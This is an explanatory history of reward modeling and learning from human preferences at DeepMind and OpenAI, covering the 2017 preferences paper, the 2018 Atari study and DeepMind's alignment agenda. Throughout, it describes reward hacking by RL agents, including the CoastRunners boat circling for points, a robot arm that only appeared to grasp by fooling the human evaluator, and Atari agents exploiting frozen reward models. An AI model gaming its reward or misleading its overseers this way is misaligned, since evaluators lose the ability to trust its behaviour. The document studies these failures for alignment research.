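# DeepMind's reward modeling agenda and OpenAI's move to language models, 2017 to 2022

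## What is reward modeling, and how did DeepMind and OpenAI come to share it?

Reward modeling is a method for training an AI system on a task for which nobody can write a good scoring rule. People compare samples of the system's behaviour and judge which are better. A neural network, the reward model, learns to predict those judgments, and the system then learns by trial and error to produce behaviour that the reward model rates highly. Most people know the method by a later name, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), because OpenAI used it to build ChatGPT. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes it as one component of post-training, the techniques that developers apply to a language model after it has learned to predict text.

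Lambert notes that the method's early uses, before it was applied to language, were often in control problems. Later work built on the version that came out of a 2017 collaboration between OpenAI, then a small nonprofit in San Francisco, and DeepMind, Google's London laboratory. Both were mainly interested in agents that act in games and simulated worlds.

### Rewards, and a boat that would not finish the race

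Reinforcement learning trains a system, called an agent, to collect as much reward as possible. At each step, the agent receives an observation from its environment, such as the pixels of a game screen, and returns an action, such as a joystick move. The policy is the part of the agent that chooses the action. The reward function is the rule that assigns a number to what the agent does, and training adjusts the policy to maximize the total over time. The agent isn't told which action was right, so if a point arrives half a minute into a game, the learning algorithm has to work out which earlier moves contributed to it. In supervised learning, by contrast, a network trains on examples that come with the correct answer, such as photographs labeled "cat" or "dog".

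Games suit reinforcement learning because they come with a score, but most useful work does not. In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, a DeepMind research agenda, Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) give answering emails and running a business as examples of tasks where the objective exists only in the user's intentions. To use reinforcement learning on such tasks, an engineer has to write a reward function by hand, and usually settles for a proxy that is easy to measure and tends to correlate with the real goal.

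The standard example of a proxy going wrong comes from OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), a post by Jack Clark and Dario Amodei. In the boat-racing video game CoastRunners, human players understand the aim as finishing quickly, preferably ahead of the other boats, but the game gives points for hitting targets along the route, not for progress around the course. Clark and Amodei assumed that the score would reflect the goal of finishing quickly well enough. The agent they trained found an isolated lagoon where three targets kept reappearing, and it circled there, timing its turns to hit each target as it came back. Its average score was 20 percent higher than that of human players, even though it caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way along the track.

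The learning algorithm worked correctly in CoastRunners. DeepMind (2020) later explained the case as one of reward shaping, or giving an agent small rewards on the way to an objective so that it learns faster. Such rewards can change which policy is best unless they have a particular mathematical form, which roughly requires that a loop back to the same situation earns no net reward. In CoastRunners a loop earned many points, so going in circles was the optimal policy for the score as written.

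Researchers call this reward hacking, which means gaining high reward by exploiting a flaw in the reward instead of doing the intended task. More careful programming only partly solves the problem. Amodei told Wiblin (2017), in *Dario Amodei on OpenAI and how AI will change the world*, that a small change in the reward can produce a big change in behaviour, and that a person reading the reward function may have no idea which behaviour it leads to. One of his examples was holding a good conversation. A programmer who tries to write out everything that goes into one will make errors, but a simple rule will leave most of it out.

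Clark and Amodei had suggested several ways around the problem. The agent could imitate human demonstrations, since nearly any human would try to finish the race. People could also evaluate what the agent did, and Clark and Amodei thought a very small amount of this feedback might have kept the boat from circling.

### The joint paper

Six months later Amodei was an author of a paper that tried the feedback route. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, trained agents on games and simulated robots without giving them access to any score. Paul Christiano, Tom Brown and Amodei did the work at OpenAI; Jan Leike, Miljan Martic and Shane Legg were at DeepMind. (Brown had moved to Google Brain, another Google research group, by the time the conference version appeared, and Christiano and colleagues add a note there that he did the work while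 at OpenAI.)

DeepMind and OpenAI were natural partners. Amodei told Wiblin that both had safety teams, and that their focus on reinforcement learning across many environments was probably one thing that set them apart from other institutions. OpenAI's safety team consisted of Amodei and Christiano, with a third person about to join, in an organisation of about 55 people. Part of the motive for working together was to avoid conflict, which Amodei thought was less likely between AI organisations whose people knew each other and collaborated. DeepMind's announcement, *Learning through human feedback* (Leike, Martic and Legg, 2017), also called for safety research to be open and collaborative so that good practices would spread widely.

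Their method runs three processes at the same time:

1. The policy acts in the environment, and an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts it to maximise the reward that the reward model predicts.
2. The program picks pairs of short clips from the agent's recent behaviour, each one to two seconds long, and shows them to a person, who answers that the left one is better, the right one is better, it's a tie, or "can't tell".
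3. The reward model trains on the answers collected so far.

Because the reward model keeps learning while the policy trains, the person gives feedback online, on the agent's current behavior. If the agent develops a bad habit, it can show up in a clip, and the person can choose the other clip in the comparison.

A deep reinforcement learning agent may need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, which is more than any person can score, but a reward model can score all of it. In these experiments, people judged less than 1 percent of the agent's behaviour, and the reward model supplied the reward for the rest. In their 2018 agenda, Leike and colleagues describe this as separating the "What?" from the "How?": people teach the reward model what to achieve, and the agent learns how to achieve it through reinforcement learning.

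Christiano and colleagues tried to remove other sources of information. They blanked out the score on the Atari screen. They also removed the signal that an episode had ended, because ending an episode whenever the robot falls over reveals that falling over is bad.

### From comparisons to a reward

A comparison is not yet a reward. A click records only that one clip was better than another, while the learning algorithm needs a number at every step. The bridge between them is a statistical model that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Let R₁ be the sum of the predicted rewards over all the steps of clip 1, and R₂ the same sum for clip 2. The model then assumes:

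P(person prefers clip 1) = exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂))

Suppose the predicted rewards sum to 1.2 for clip 1 and 0.2 for clip 2. Then exp(1.2) is about 3.32 and exp(0.2) about 1.22, so the predicted probability that the person prefers clip 1 is 3.32 / 4.54, or 0.73. The loss, which training tries to reduce, is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the person's actual answer. If the person picks clip 1, the loss is −ln 0.73 = 0.31. If the person picks clip 2, it is −ln 0.27 = 1.31. Either way, training raises the predicted rewards of the chosen clip and lowers those of the other, but it pushes nearly three times as hard when the person picks clip 2, the choice the model thought less likely. A tie counts as half a vote for each clip and pulls the two sums together.

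Only the difference between the sums matters. Sums of 101.2 and 100.2 would also give 0.73, so the comparisons cannot fix the absolute level of the reward, and the program has to rescale the reward model's output before the policy trains on it. Elo ratings in chess use the same idea, predicting who wins from the gap between two ratings.

Christiano and colleagues assumed a 10 percent chance that the person answers at random, because people misclick even when one clip is obviously better. This assumption lowers the example's prediction from 0.73 to 0.71. It also keeps every prediction at or below 0.95, so one careless answer cannot produce an enormous loss.

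"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" used human comparisons rather than scores because people gave much more consistent comparisons, especially on the robot tasks. The experiments also tested this choice with a synthetic oracle, a program that replaces the human annotator and answers from the task's true score. Learning from comparisons worked much better than learning from scores on the robot tasks, but neither was consistently better on Atari.

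### What the agents learned

The robot experiments covered eight tasks in a physics simulator, such as making a legged figure run. With 700 human comparisons per task, the agents nearly matched agents trained on the true reward function. Human answers ranged from half as efficient as the oracle's to equally efficient, except on a task with a robot called Ant, where they were clearly better, apparently because the instructions asked people to prefer clips in which the robot stood upright. With 1,400 oracle answers, agents did slightly better than those trained on the true reward. The authors guess that this is because the learned reward also credits behaviour that usually comes just before success, which makes it easier to learn from.

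Atari was harder. Contractors gave 5,500 comparisons per game on seven games, taking three to five seconds for each. On BeamRider and Pong, 3,300 oracle answers were enough for the agent to match or come close to ordinary reinforcement learning. It approached that level more slowly on Seaquest and Q*bert, and never reached it on Space Invaders and Breakout. Human answers mostly worked as well as the oracle's or slightly worse, except on Q*bert and Enduro. On Q*bert, the agent trained on human answers could not beat the first level, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing. Enduro is a driving game in which random exploration rarely gets past another car. People rewarded any progress towards overtaking, and the agent outperformed the standard algorithm trained on the real score.

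Each of the human results comes from a single run, so the ranking of individual games deserves little weight, though the general pattern is more reliable. In DeepMind's announcement, Leike and colleagues were blunter about the failures than the paper was, writing that the system "failed to work at all" on Q*bert and Breakout.

Matching known scores was a test of the method, which was meant to teach behaviours that have no score. The backflip became the best-known example. Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, learned to flip, land upright and repeat from about 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour of human time, while the policy accumulated about 70 hours of simulated experience. According to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), the team also spent two hours writing a backflip reward by hand, and the resulting flip worked but looked much less elegant. Another simulated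 robot learned to run on one leg from 800 comparisons, and an Enduro agent learned from about 1,300 to stay level with other cars, contrary to the aim of the game. The researchers supplied the feedback for these behaviours themselves and judged the results by eye.

Human judgment was also no longer too expensive for the method to be practical. Christiano and colleagues estimated that one Atari run cost about $25 in computing, and that 5,000 labels cost about $36 if the labeller earned the US minimum wage.

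In 2017, when the researchers collected all the comparisons at the start of training, a Pong agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points without ever scoring, and played endless rallies. The reward model had trained only on early, clumsy play, so its predictions could be far too high in the unlabeled situations the policy reached later. The policy then learned to seek out those situations, much as the boat race agent had exploited a programmed reward. The researchers concluded from these failures that human feedback has to continue during training.

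The other failure is harder to fix with more labels, because the person giving them is mistaken. OpenAI described a robot that was supposed to grasp an object but instead placed its gripper between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to be grasping it. The team fixed this case by adding visual cues that made depth easier to judge.

### Earlier work, and two paths afterwards

Earlier systems had also learned from human judgment. In 2009 Bradley Knox and Peter Stone presented TAMER, which learns a reward function from ratings a person gives while watching the agent. In 2012 Riad Akrour and colleagues used comparisons in the same basic approach as the 2017 paper, but on problems with at most four degrees of freedom and with a reward built from hand-coded features. Aaron Wilson and colleagues used comparisons of short segments the same year, though only from a simulated human.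 Christiano and colleagues acknowledge this work and name scale as their key contribution. They used deep networks, worked from raw game images or with robots that had dozens of degrees of freedom, and taught much more complex behaviour. Akrour's group had asked people to judge whole trajectories. Using short clips instead helped Christiano and colleagues gather about a hundred times as many comparisons in less than ten times the human hours.

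In June 2017 both organisations expected to keep collaborating, and for a while they did. *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018) was a DeepMind-led follow-up with two co-authors from OpenAI. But in September 2019 *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) applied the method to text, and every author was at OpenAI, including Christiano, Brown and Amodei. That December Leike, still at DeepMind, described how the two organisations' interests differed in a Future of Life Institute podcast interview, *On DeepMind, AI Safety, and Recursive Reward Modeling with Jan Leike* (2019). He said that much of the discussion at OpenAI centred on question answering and fine-tuning language models, while his own team wanted to train agents that act in the world.

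## How did the Atari system combine demonstrations with preferences, and what did it find?

In the 2017 experiments, an Atari agent started out pressing buttons at random, and people compared clips of its play. This works badly when a game is hard to get started in, because clips of aimless play look much alike and comparing them gives the reward model almost no information. In November 2018, Borja Ibarz and five colleagues published a system in which a person first shows the agent how to play, and people start judging the agent's play after that. Ibarz, Jan Leike, Tobias Pohlen and Shane Legg were at DeepMind, and Geoffrey Irving and Dario Amodei were at OpenAI.

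The researchers wanted to solve two problems: poor exploration and the slow rate at which comparisons get information out of a person. Comparisons yield a few hundred bits per hour, since annotators made about 750 an hour and a choice between left and right carries at most one bit. Someone playing an Atari game picks one of 18 joystick actions 15 times a second, or 54,000 times an hour. Most of those choices are easy to predict from the one before, but playing still provides much more information per hour than comparing.

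A demonstrator has to know how to do the task, while an annotator only has to recognise when it is going well. An agent that only imitates can't do much better than the person it copies. So Ibarz and colleagues used demonstrations to get the agent into the interesting parts of a game, and comparisons to help it improve on what it had copied.

The demonstrations were recordings of an expert game tester that Todd Hester and colleagues had used to develop the learning algorithm described below. Ibarz and colleagues list three to nine recorded episodes per game, from about 12 minutes of play in Breakout to 84 minutes in Q*bert. The recordings for all nine games total less than six hours.

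### The training protocol

Training starts with a preparatory phase (steps 1 to 5 below) and then settles into a loop:

1. The policy trains on the demonstrations alone, for 20,000 batches of data.
2. This policy plays the game, and the program picks 500 random pairs of clips from its play. Each clip lasts 25 steps, or about 1.7 seconds.
3. The annotator labels the pairs, and the program throws out any pair that the annotator can't compare.
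4. The reward model trains on these labels for 50,000 batches.
5. The policy trains on the demonstrations again, for 60,000 batches, this time with rewards from the reward model.
6. For 500 rounds, the policy plays and learns for 100,000 steps with the reward model held fixed, the annotator labels clips from that play, and the reward model trains for another 6,250 batches on all the labels so far.

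The policy has to imitate the demonstrations before anyone labels clips, because otherwise the first clips would show random play. It trains on the demonstrations a second time because part of its learning algorithm needs a reward for every recorded timestep, and the reward model outputs only small random numbers until step 4.

A program can compare clips at the end of every round. Human annotators did so about every six hours, or once every 12 rounds, so a full run with people must have taken around ten days.

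### How the policy learns from both

The 2017 Atari agents learned with an algorithm that adjusts the policy directly. Ibarz and colleagues switched to deep Q-learning from demonstrations (DQfD), which Hester's group had developed. In DQfD, a neural network takes the screen as input and estimates a value for each of the 18 actions. An action's value is the total reward expected if the agent takes it now and plays well afterwards, with later rewards counting for less. The policy is to take the action with the highest value, apart from an occasional random one.

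Training reduces a loss with three terms:

J = J_Q + λ₂ · J_E + λ₃ · J_L2

J_Q measures whether the values agree with each other. The value of an action should equal the reward it brings plus 0.99 times the value of the best action in the situation that follows. If an action brings a reward of 0.1 and the best next action has a value of 2, the first action's value should be 0.1 + 0.99 × 2 = 2.08. If the network estimated 1.9, training raises the estimate. Over many steps, this passes credit back from a reward to the moves that led to it.

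J_E, the imitation term, applies only to the demonstrations. It penalises the network unless the expert's action has a value at least 1 higher than every other action, and it needs no reward. J_L2 penalises large weights, which makes it harder for the network to memorise a handful of recorded games. The constants λ₂ and λ₃ set how much the imitation and weight terms count.

The agent also keeps a memory of its last million steps and learns from samples of it, favouring steps where its estimates were furthest off. New steps replace the oldest ones, but the demonstrations stay permanently, and a bonus makes the agent sample them more often. The memory stores no rewards. The reward model scores each step afresh whenever the agent samples it, so a new label can change what the agent learns from steps it took long before.

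All this ties the policy closely to the demonstrator. The program rescales the learned reward to a standard deviation of 0.05 to keep training stable, so the imitation margin of 1 is twenty times that standard deviation. Staying close to the demonstrator helps when the demonstrator plays well, but it caused trouble in a game where the demonstrator didn't play well.

### The reward model and its free labels

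The reward model turns comparisons into rewards with the same formula as the 2017 paper. It takes the last four observations of the game, shrunk to 84 by 84 pixels and converted to greyscale, and outputs one number. The input leaves out the agent's action because including it did not improve results.

A few thousand labelled pairs is a small training set for a deep network, so Ibarz and colleagues took several precautions against memorisation. They held back more than a third of the labels to check for it, added noise to the images, and kept the 2017 assumption that an annotator answers at random 10 percent of the time. A random answer is right half the time, so this allows for about 5 percent wrong labels. The real annotators in these experiments got between 5 and 10 percent wrong.

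In 2017, Christiano and colleagues trained an ensemble of several reward models and used the disagreement between them to choose which clips to show. On Atari, this did no better than picking clips at random and slowed down the updates, so the 2018 system used a single reward model and randomly chosen clips.

In some experiments, the demonstrations also provided labels for the reward model. The 500 pairs from step 2 contain 1,000 clips. The program paired each clip with a random demonstration clip and labeled the demonstration as better, which added 1,000 labels without taking any of the annotator's time. These automatic labels rely on the expert always playing better than the beginner agent, which is usually true, though Breakout was a partial exception.

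### Nine hours of labels, and a program to give them

The full budget was 6,800 labels per run, with 500 at the start and 6,300 spread over the 500 rounds. At 750 labels an hour, that is about nine hours of work. The annotator sees two 25-step clips for each label, so the labels cover at most 340,000 steps, or 0.7 percent of the agent's 50 million, which amount to nearly 39 days of continuous play. Labelling is heaviest early on, while the agent's behaviour changes fastest, and falls from roughly 50 labels per round to 5 by the end. Ibarz and colleagues also ran everything with a half, a quarter and a sixth of the budget, down to 1,133 labels.

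In most of the experiments, a synthetic oracle replaced the human annotators and labeled comparisons using the game's true score, as in some of the 2017 runs. The main comparison covered three setups that used comparisons, four label budgets and nine games, with three runs of each combination, for a total of 324 runs and more than a million labels. At the annotators' pace, that many labels would have taken about 1,400 hours.

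The oracle also helped Ibarz and colleagues find out why an agent failed. They list four possible causes: the reward model may not fit the labels, the agent may fail to maximise the learned reward, the annotator may click on the wrong clip, or the annotator may want something other than a high score. With oracle labels, only the first two causes remain. They could then make the oracle give wrong answers at a chosen rate to measure the effect of mistakes alone. If real annotators still got worse results than an oracle with the same error rate, they probably wanted something other than a high score.

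Conference reviewers questioned the use of an oracle in the paper by Ibarz and colleagues. One worried that the oracle was only helping the agent reconstruct the game's own score, which would weaken the case for using the method where no score exists. Another asked whether the oracle was a fair substitute for a person, since it can tell a clip worth 2,000 points from one worth 2,003. Both objections have force. The large, repeated experiments show what an agent can learn from comparisons when the annotator is consistent and agrees with the game's score. There is much less evidence about human annotators, with a single run per game at each of two labeling budgets.

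### Results on nine games

Six of the nine games came from the 2017 paper: Beamrider, Breakout, Enduro, Pong, Q*bert and Seaquest. Ibarz and colleagues dropped Space Invaders because there were no demonstrations for it. They added Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye because these games are hard to explore. In Montezuma's Revenge, for example, the player has to get past ladders, ropes and a rolling skull to reach a key before scoring any points.

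Ibarz and colleagues give two counts of the games in which the combined method beat pure imitation. They report seven in the abstract and again in the discussion, where the figure is for about 1,000 comparisons, close to the smallest budget. In the results section, agents with both demonstrations and comparisons beat agents with only demonstrations in every game except Private Eye, which makes eight. The counts most likely differ because one game needed more comparisons than the smallest budget provided. In six games the combined method won under every condition.

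In Private Eye, a detective game with very few rewards, comparisons made the agent much worse than imitation alone. The automatic labels fixed this. They also helped in Hero and Montezuma's Revenge, made no significant difference in most other games, and hurt performance in Breakout. The best way to play Breakout is to dig a tunnel through the wall of bricks and bounce the ball around behind it, which the game tester had never done. Training on the automatic labels led the reward model to give higher rewards to the tester's more ordinary play.

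Demonstrations helped more in some games than in others. Without them, agents made no progress in Montezuma's Revenge or Private Eye, however many comparisons they got. When an agent plays these games badly, the oracle's comparisons provide little information, because in most pairs neither clip contains any points and the answer is a tie. In Hero, extra comparisons did not help without demonstrations. In Q*bert, an agent with demonstrations and about 1,100 labels outscored an agent with no demonstrations and 6,800 labels. In most of the remaining games, demonstrations made no significant difference.

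Using just a fifth of the recorded demonstrations, typically a single episode, already improved results significantly, and using half did about as well as using the full set. A reviewer had asked whether annotators should spend their time recording more play instead of labelling clips. These results suggest that more recordings would not have helped much.

Demonstrations typically halved the human time needed to reach a given level of performance. Ibarz and colleagues scored every game on a scale from 0 for random play to 1 for the best result in any setup. The worst game with demonstrations, automatic labels and 3,400 comparisons scored higher than the median game with 6,800 comparisons and no demonstrations.

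In Enduro, a driving game, however, the agent did worse with demonstrations. Ibarz and colleagues report that the game tester averaged 641 points, an agent with no demonstrations reached 1,600, and one with demonstrations and automatic labels reached 1,200. Rohin Shah, who summarised the paper in the *Alignment Newsletter*, took its main lesson to be that good demonstrations convey a lot, but poor ones override the more accurate information in the comparisons. He was surprised that demonstrations took priority, since people are probably more reliable at judging than at playing, and suggested a system that detects when demonstrations and comparisons conflict and then relies on the comparisons.

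Ibarz and colleagues had tried the simpler approach of phasing out the imitation term during training. Scores rose in Enduro but fell in Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, where the agent still needed the term. A fixed schedule can't suit both kinds of game, so Shah's suggestion, or something like it, would have been the natural next step.

### How good were the agents?

The paper describes the agents as superhuman in Pong and Enduro, but the game tester lost at Pong by an average of 8 points and never did better than a draw. The agent won by 19 out of a possible 21. This shows that the agent could play much better than the person it had copied, which imitation alone could not have achieved. By the averages in the appendix, the agent also outscored the tester in Breakout, by 85 to 38. The paper doesn't count that game as superhuman, and results in it varied a great deal between runs.

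The appendix also compares these agents with DQfD agents trained on the real score. One reviewer had called this the proper comparison for a method that relies on an oracle. The table below shows six of the nine games. The agents trained on the learned reward had the full budget of oracle labels, demonstrations and automatic labels.

| Game | Game tester's average | Agent trained on learned reward | Agent trained on true score |
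|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | −8 | 19 | 11 |
| Private Eye | 72,415 | 52,000 | 42,500 |
| Enduro | 641 | 1,200 | 1,930 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 33,220 | 3,000 | 4,640 |
| Hero | 71,023 | 35,000 | 106,000 |
| Seaquest | 74,374 | 500 | 12,400 |

Agents trained on the learned reward did better than agents trained on the true score in Pong and Private Eye and worse in the other seven games, including the three that the table leaves out. Ibarz and colleagues object that the comparison is uneven, because agents trained on the true score get feedback at every step, while theirs got it on less than 1 percent of steps, and an ordinary agent under the same restriction would do very badly. That is a fair defence of the method's efficiency, but in Montezuma's Revenge, the hardest of the games, the agent still scored less than a tenth of what the demonstrator did.

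Seaquest is the clearest failure. The player commands a submarine, shoots enemies and picks up divers, and must surface before the oxygen runs out. The agents never learned to surface, for two reasons. First, as in 2017, the experiments hid the signal that a game had ended, so play looked like one endless episode. Second, although the oracle counted the end of a game as a small penalty in every game except Pong, the agent in Seaquest more than made up for it with the extra time it could spend shooting.

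The other cause is that a comparison records which clip is better but not by how much. Bringing a full load of divers to the surface is worth far more than shooting an enemy, but if one clip earned 10 points, the label is the same whether the other earned 11 or 100. The reward model can learn the size of the difference only if the labeled pairs include the right chain of intermediate comparisons, and randomly chosen clips may not provide one.

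The learning algorithm also made a large difference. Without demonstrations, the new agents scored about 3,000 in Beamrider, where the 2017 agents had scored 10,000, and 5,800 in Q*bert, against 13,000. In Enduro, the new agents reached 1,600, while the 2017 agents, trained with oracle labels, scored nothing. Ibarz and colleagues conclude that reward learning works with two very different algorithms, which seems right. But these gaps are as large as many of the effects of demonstrations, so the ranking of individual games reflects the learning algorithm as much as the feedback.

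### Why people did worse than the oracle

The human annotators were contractors with no background in reinforcement learning who were told to judge only what they could see in the clip. In most games, agents trained on their labels did about as well as agents trained by the oracle. They did better in Beamrider and clearly worse in Breakout, Pong and Montezuma's Revenge.

Ibarz and colleagues trace much of this to annotators who tried to be helpful. In Pong and Breakout, they rewarded the agent for hitting the ball, which is sensible for a beginner, and prioritized this over scoring. The agent then sometimes gained reward by letting the ball go, because the restart offered an easy hit. In Montezuma's Revenge, the annotators marked down clips in which the character died, although the game doesn't deduct points for dying, and the agent became passive.

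In games that are hard to explore, the labels show that people preferred clips in which the agent seemed to be exploring in a particular direction. This is reward shaping again, as in CoastRunners, except that here people did it through their labels. Although people can see which direction looks promising, their labels led to what Ibarz and colleagues call "reward pits", places where the agent kept repeating some fruitless behaviour because the reward model had learned to give it high reward. A demonstration gives more consistent guidance because it continues until the player scores.

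Labelers' mistakes explain the rest. When the oracle made mistakes as often as people did, performance hardly changed in most games but dropped sharply in Montezuma's Revenge. Few clips from that game show any points being scored, so each informative label matters more.

How well the reward models matched the true score is partly a matter of judgement. Ibarz and colleagues plotted the modelled reward against the true score and found them reasonably well aligned in most games when the labels came from the oracle. Leike and colleagues reprinted the plots for all nine games in their research agenda the same month, and called the fit poor in Private Eye, Breakout and Montezuma's Revenge.

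A reward model can also make poor predictions and still train a good agent. The reward model for Enduro, a driving game, made the worst predictions of all, with a loss more than four times the lowest possible. The car earns points continuously, so two nearly identical clips can differ by a single point, and the reward model never learned to tell them apart. It did learn that crashes are bad, which was enough for the agent to drive well.

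### What happened when the labels stopped

Ibarz and colleagues tested whether a finished reward model makes learning easier, as it should if it gives a new agent sensible rewards from the first step. They took the reward model from the best run in each game, froze it so that no new labels could change it, and trained a new agent from scratch. The new agent did not do significantly better in any game than agents whose reward model had kept learning alongside them, and it did much worse in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. In those three games, the predicted reward kept rising while the actual score collapsed.

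Leike described the exploit in Hero in his Future of Life Institute interview. The player earns points by shooting spiders with a laser. The agent learned to stand very close to a spider, start shooting and then turn around, so that the shot went the other way. The reward model rewarded the shot as if it were about to hit. The spider survived, so the agent could repeat this indefinitely.

The other two exploits were similar. In Montezuma's Revenge the agent appeared to start grabbing the key, and in Private Eye it took actions that seemed to lead to catching a suspect. Each time the reward came a moment too early, and the agent collected it without completing the task. *Specification Gaming Examples*, a public list of cases in which a system met the letter of its objective without doing what its designers intended, includes all three exploits.

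The short clips probably explain this. Each label records only that one stretch of 25 steps was better than another, so the reward model has to infer which steps deserved the credit. In its training data, a shot fired at close range was nearly always followed by a dead spider, so it made little difference whether the model rewarded the shot or the hit. The distinction matters a great deal once an agent can fire the shot without making the hit. Ibarz and colleagues found that the learned reward followed the true score less closely over 25 steps than over 1,000, and they connect this to the exploits because an agent can take advantage of rewards that come at slightly the wrong time.

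Online feedback closes these loopholes, because the annotator can mark down clips in which the agent misses spiders on purpose. Ibarz and colleagues saw brief periods during ordinary training when the predicted reward rose while the score fell, especially when labels contained many mistakes. They found persistent reward hacking only with a frozen reward model, and concluded that continued human feedback during training is effective at preventing it in Atari games.

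The experiment supports most of that conclusion, but its support for the word "human" is weak. Both the frozen reward models and the online runs used for comparison relied on an oracle, so the feedback that closed the loopholes came from a program with perfect access to the score. Real annotators gave feedback throughout the Pong and Breakout runs, and the agent still learned to drop the ball for an easy hit. Ibarz and colleagues class this as a difference between what the annotators wanted and what the game rewards, but the annotators probably didn't want it either.

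Leike and colleagues reprinted one of the frozen-model curves in their agenda. They wrote that the greatest weakness of the approach may be the uncertainty over whether better reward models can overcome this problem in practice.

### Was it a reward function at all?

The frozen test took up half a page of the paper, but McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) made it the whole subject of *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*. They argue that if a reward model works only for the agent it was trained with, the method hasn't learned a reward function in any useful sense. At most it has learned a policy, with the reward model as an aid in training. Someone who needs only that policy can discard the reward model, but the failure matters to anyone who hopes to reuse the learned reward later, say with a better learning algorithm.

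The main experiment used HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, with synthetic labels. It varied how long the original agent trained between rounds of labelling, from a total of 1 million steps to 8 million, while keeping the number of comparisons the same. More training made the original agent run better but made the reward model worse for training new agents.

McKinney and colleagues think the labels cause this effect. A well-trained agent runs well in nearly every clip, so the comparisons provide a lot of information about good running but very little about how to get from flailing to running, which a new agent has to learn. The effect did not appear in their simplest environments, where the agent moves between a few separate states.

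In one of those environments, McKinney and colleagues partly fixed the problem by averaging five reward models. The agent earned reward for staying in the inner of two rooms, so the original agent rarely entered the outer one. The reward model's output for the outer room was therefore close to arbitrary and sometimes much too high. Some new agents trained on a single reward model did better than the original, but almost as many scored close to zero. Averaging mostly cancelled out the falsely high outputs, and every new agent trained on the average did at least as well as the original.

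The 2017 system averaged several reward models. Ibarz and colleagues dropped this ensemble from the 2018 Atari system because it did not help to choose clips, and they may have lost some protection against exploits as a result. Nobody has shown this for Atari, and McKinney and colleagues warn that what helps in small environments may not help in large ones.

Later work suggests that the problem is manageable but still there. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) applied the same test to a method that uses feedback to correct a flawed reward. New agents trained on the corrected rewards did nearly as well as possible in simulations of traffic control, glucose monitoring and a pandemic. In glucose monitoring, though, performance got worse when the new agent trained for much longer than the agent used during the repair. The paper's advice is to train both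 agents for the same number of steps, which in effect stops the new agent before it finds the remaining loopholes.

### Ideas that didn't help

Ibarz and colleagues end their appendix with a list of things that failed, several of them attempts to use fewer labels. The agent produces millions of unlabelled screens, so they tried semi-supervised learning, in which a network learns from a few labelled examples and many unlabelled ones. This brought little improvement and made training less stable. They also asked for comparisons between pairs of demonstration clips, to cover more of the game, and saw no change.

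The system was also sensitive to small visual differences. At one point, the black patch that hid the score was in a slightly different place in the demonstrations than on the agent's screens. This wouldn't have mattered to a person, but the agent's score fell to zero in the games that depend most on demonstrations. Standard methods for making the agent more robust, such as adding noise, made performance worse.

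The policy and the reward model both have to learn to interpret the game's screen, and presumably they need to recognise many of the same things. But sharing parts of the network between them, or copying parts from one to the other, destabilised training. Ibarz and colleagues also tried starting the reward model with layers from a network already trained to classify the small photographs in the standard CIFAR collection. This made slightly better use of the labels in a few games. They report this result together with the result for layers with random weights, so it is unclear whether the training on photographs helped much. The main experiments used none of these methods, and each reward model learned to interpret its game's screen from a few thousand pairs of clips.

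## What did DeepMind's 2018 research agenda propose?

In the same month as the Atari paper, Jan Leike and five colleagues at DeepMind published *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*. It discusses how to get from agents that learn Atari games from short clips to agents that do a person's work on a computer, and what might go wrong on the way. It contains no new experiments.

Leike and colleagues define the agent alignment problem as the question "How can we create agents that behave in accordance with the user's intentions?" Part of the difficulty is that users want some surprises. In 2016 DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol in a game in which its 37th move was decisive, and no human would have played that move. The boat that circled in CoastRunners also did something no human would have done. Leike told the Future of Life Institute that the difference is that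 Move 37 served the goal of winning the game, while circling did nothing to finish the race. Simply training an agent to act as a person would prevent the circling, but it would also prevent moves like Move 37.

The setting is ordinary reinforcement learning without a reward function. The agent still acts and observes, but it learns the goal from the user, for example through demonstrations, ratings or comparisons. How hard this is depends on the task. A robot arm can do less damage than an agent with a web browser, and an agent that picks music can do less than one that cleans a room. A more capable agent is more likely to find unintended solutions, though it may also be better at avoiding accidents.

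### One agent, one user

The agenda covers one agent that works for one user. Leike and colleagues leave out what they call the preference payload: whose preferences the agent should follow, how to weigh different users against each other, and when the agent should disobey. They argue that their method would work whatever the answers are, as long as people can supply enough feedback. Leike (2019) again calls these questions important and sets them aside in *Scalable agent alignment*, a set of slides for a talk.

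Within that limit, the authors make three demands of a solution:

- **Scalable:** it should keep working for agents that outperform people in many domains, since otherwise it is only a stopgap.
- **Economical:** an aligned agent should cost no more and perform no worse than other agents, so that nobody has an incentive to build the unaligned kind.
- **Pragmatic:** it should be good enough in practice, even if some safety problems stay open. Physicists flew to the moon without having unified gravity with the other forces.

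DeepMind's 2018 agenda sets out the research questions whose answers would show whether reward modeling scales. The researchers warn against reading it as a plan that would achieve alignment if carried out.

### Can a network learn what people want?

The agenda rests on two assumptions. The first is "We can learn user intentions to a sufficiently high accuracy." Most people learn what others want, and neural networks already learn concepts that nobody can define precisely, such as the difference between a picture of a cat and one of a dog. Leike and colleagues acknowledge that small, deliberate changes to an input can make a network give wrong answers, and that networks do badly on unfamiliar data. They consider these problems relevant but do not think they contradict the assumption.

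The evidence in 2018 was mixed. In the Atari study, the learned reward followed the true score closely in some games and poorly in others. The fit was close in Hero, but a new agent still exploited that game's frozen reward model. A reward model that is accurate on ordinary play can therefore fall short of "sufficiently high" accuracy when an agent is, in effect, searching for its mistakes.

### Is judging easier than doing?

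The second assumption is that, for many tasks, evaluating an outcome is easier than producing the right behaviour. If so, people can train agents to do things that people can't do themselves. Leike gave an example in the Future of Life Institute interview: he could tell from a video whether an agent was doing a backflip, though he couldn't do one himself.

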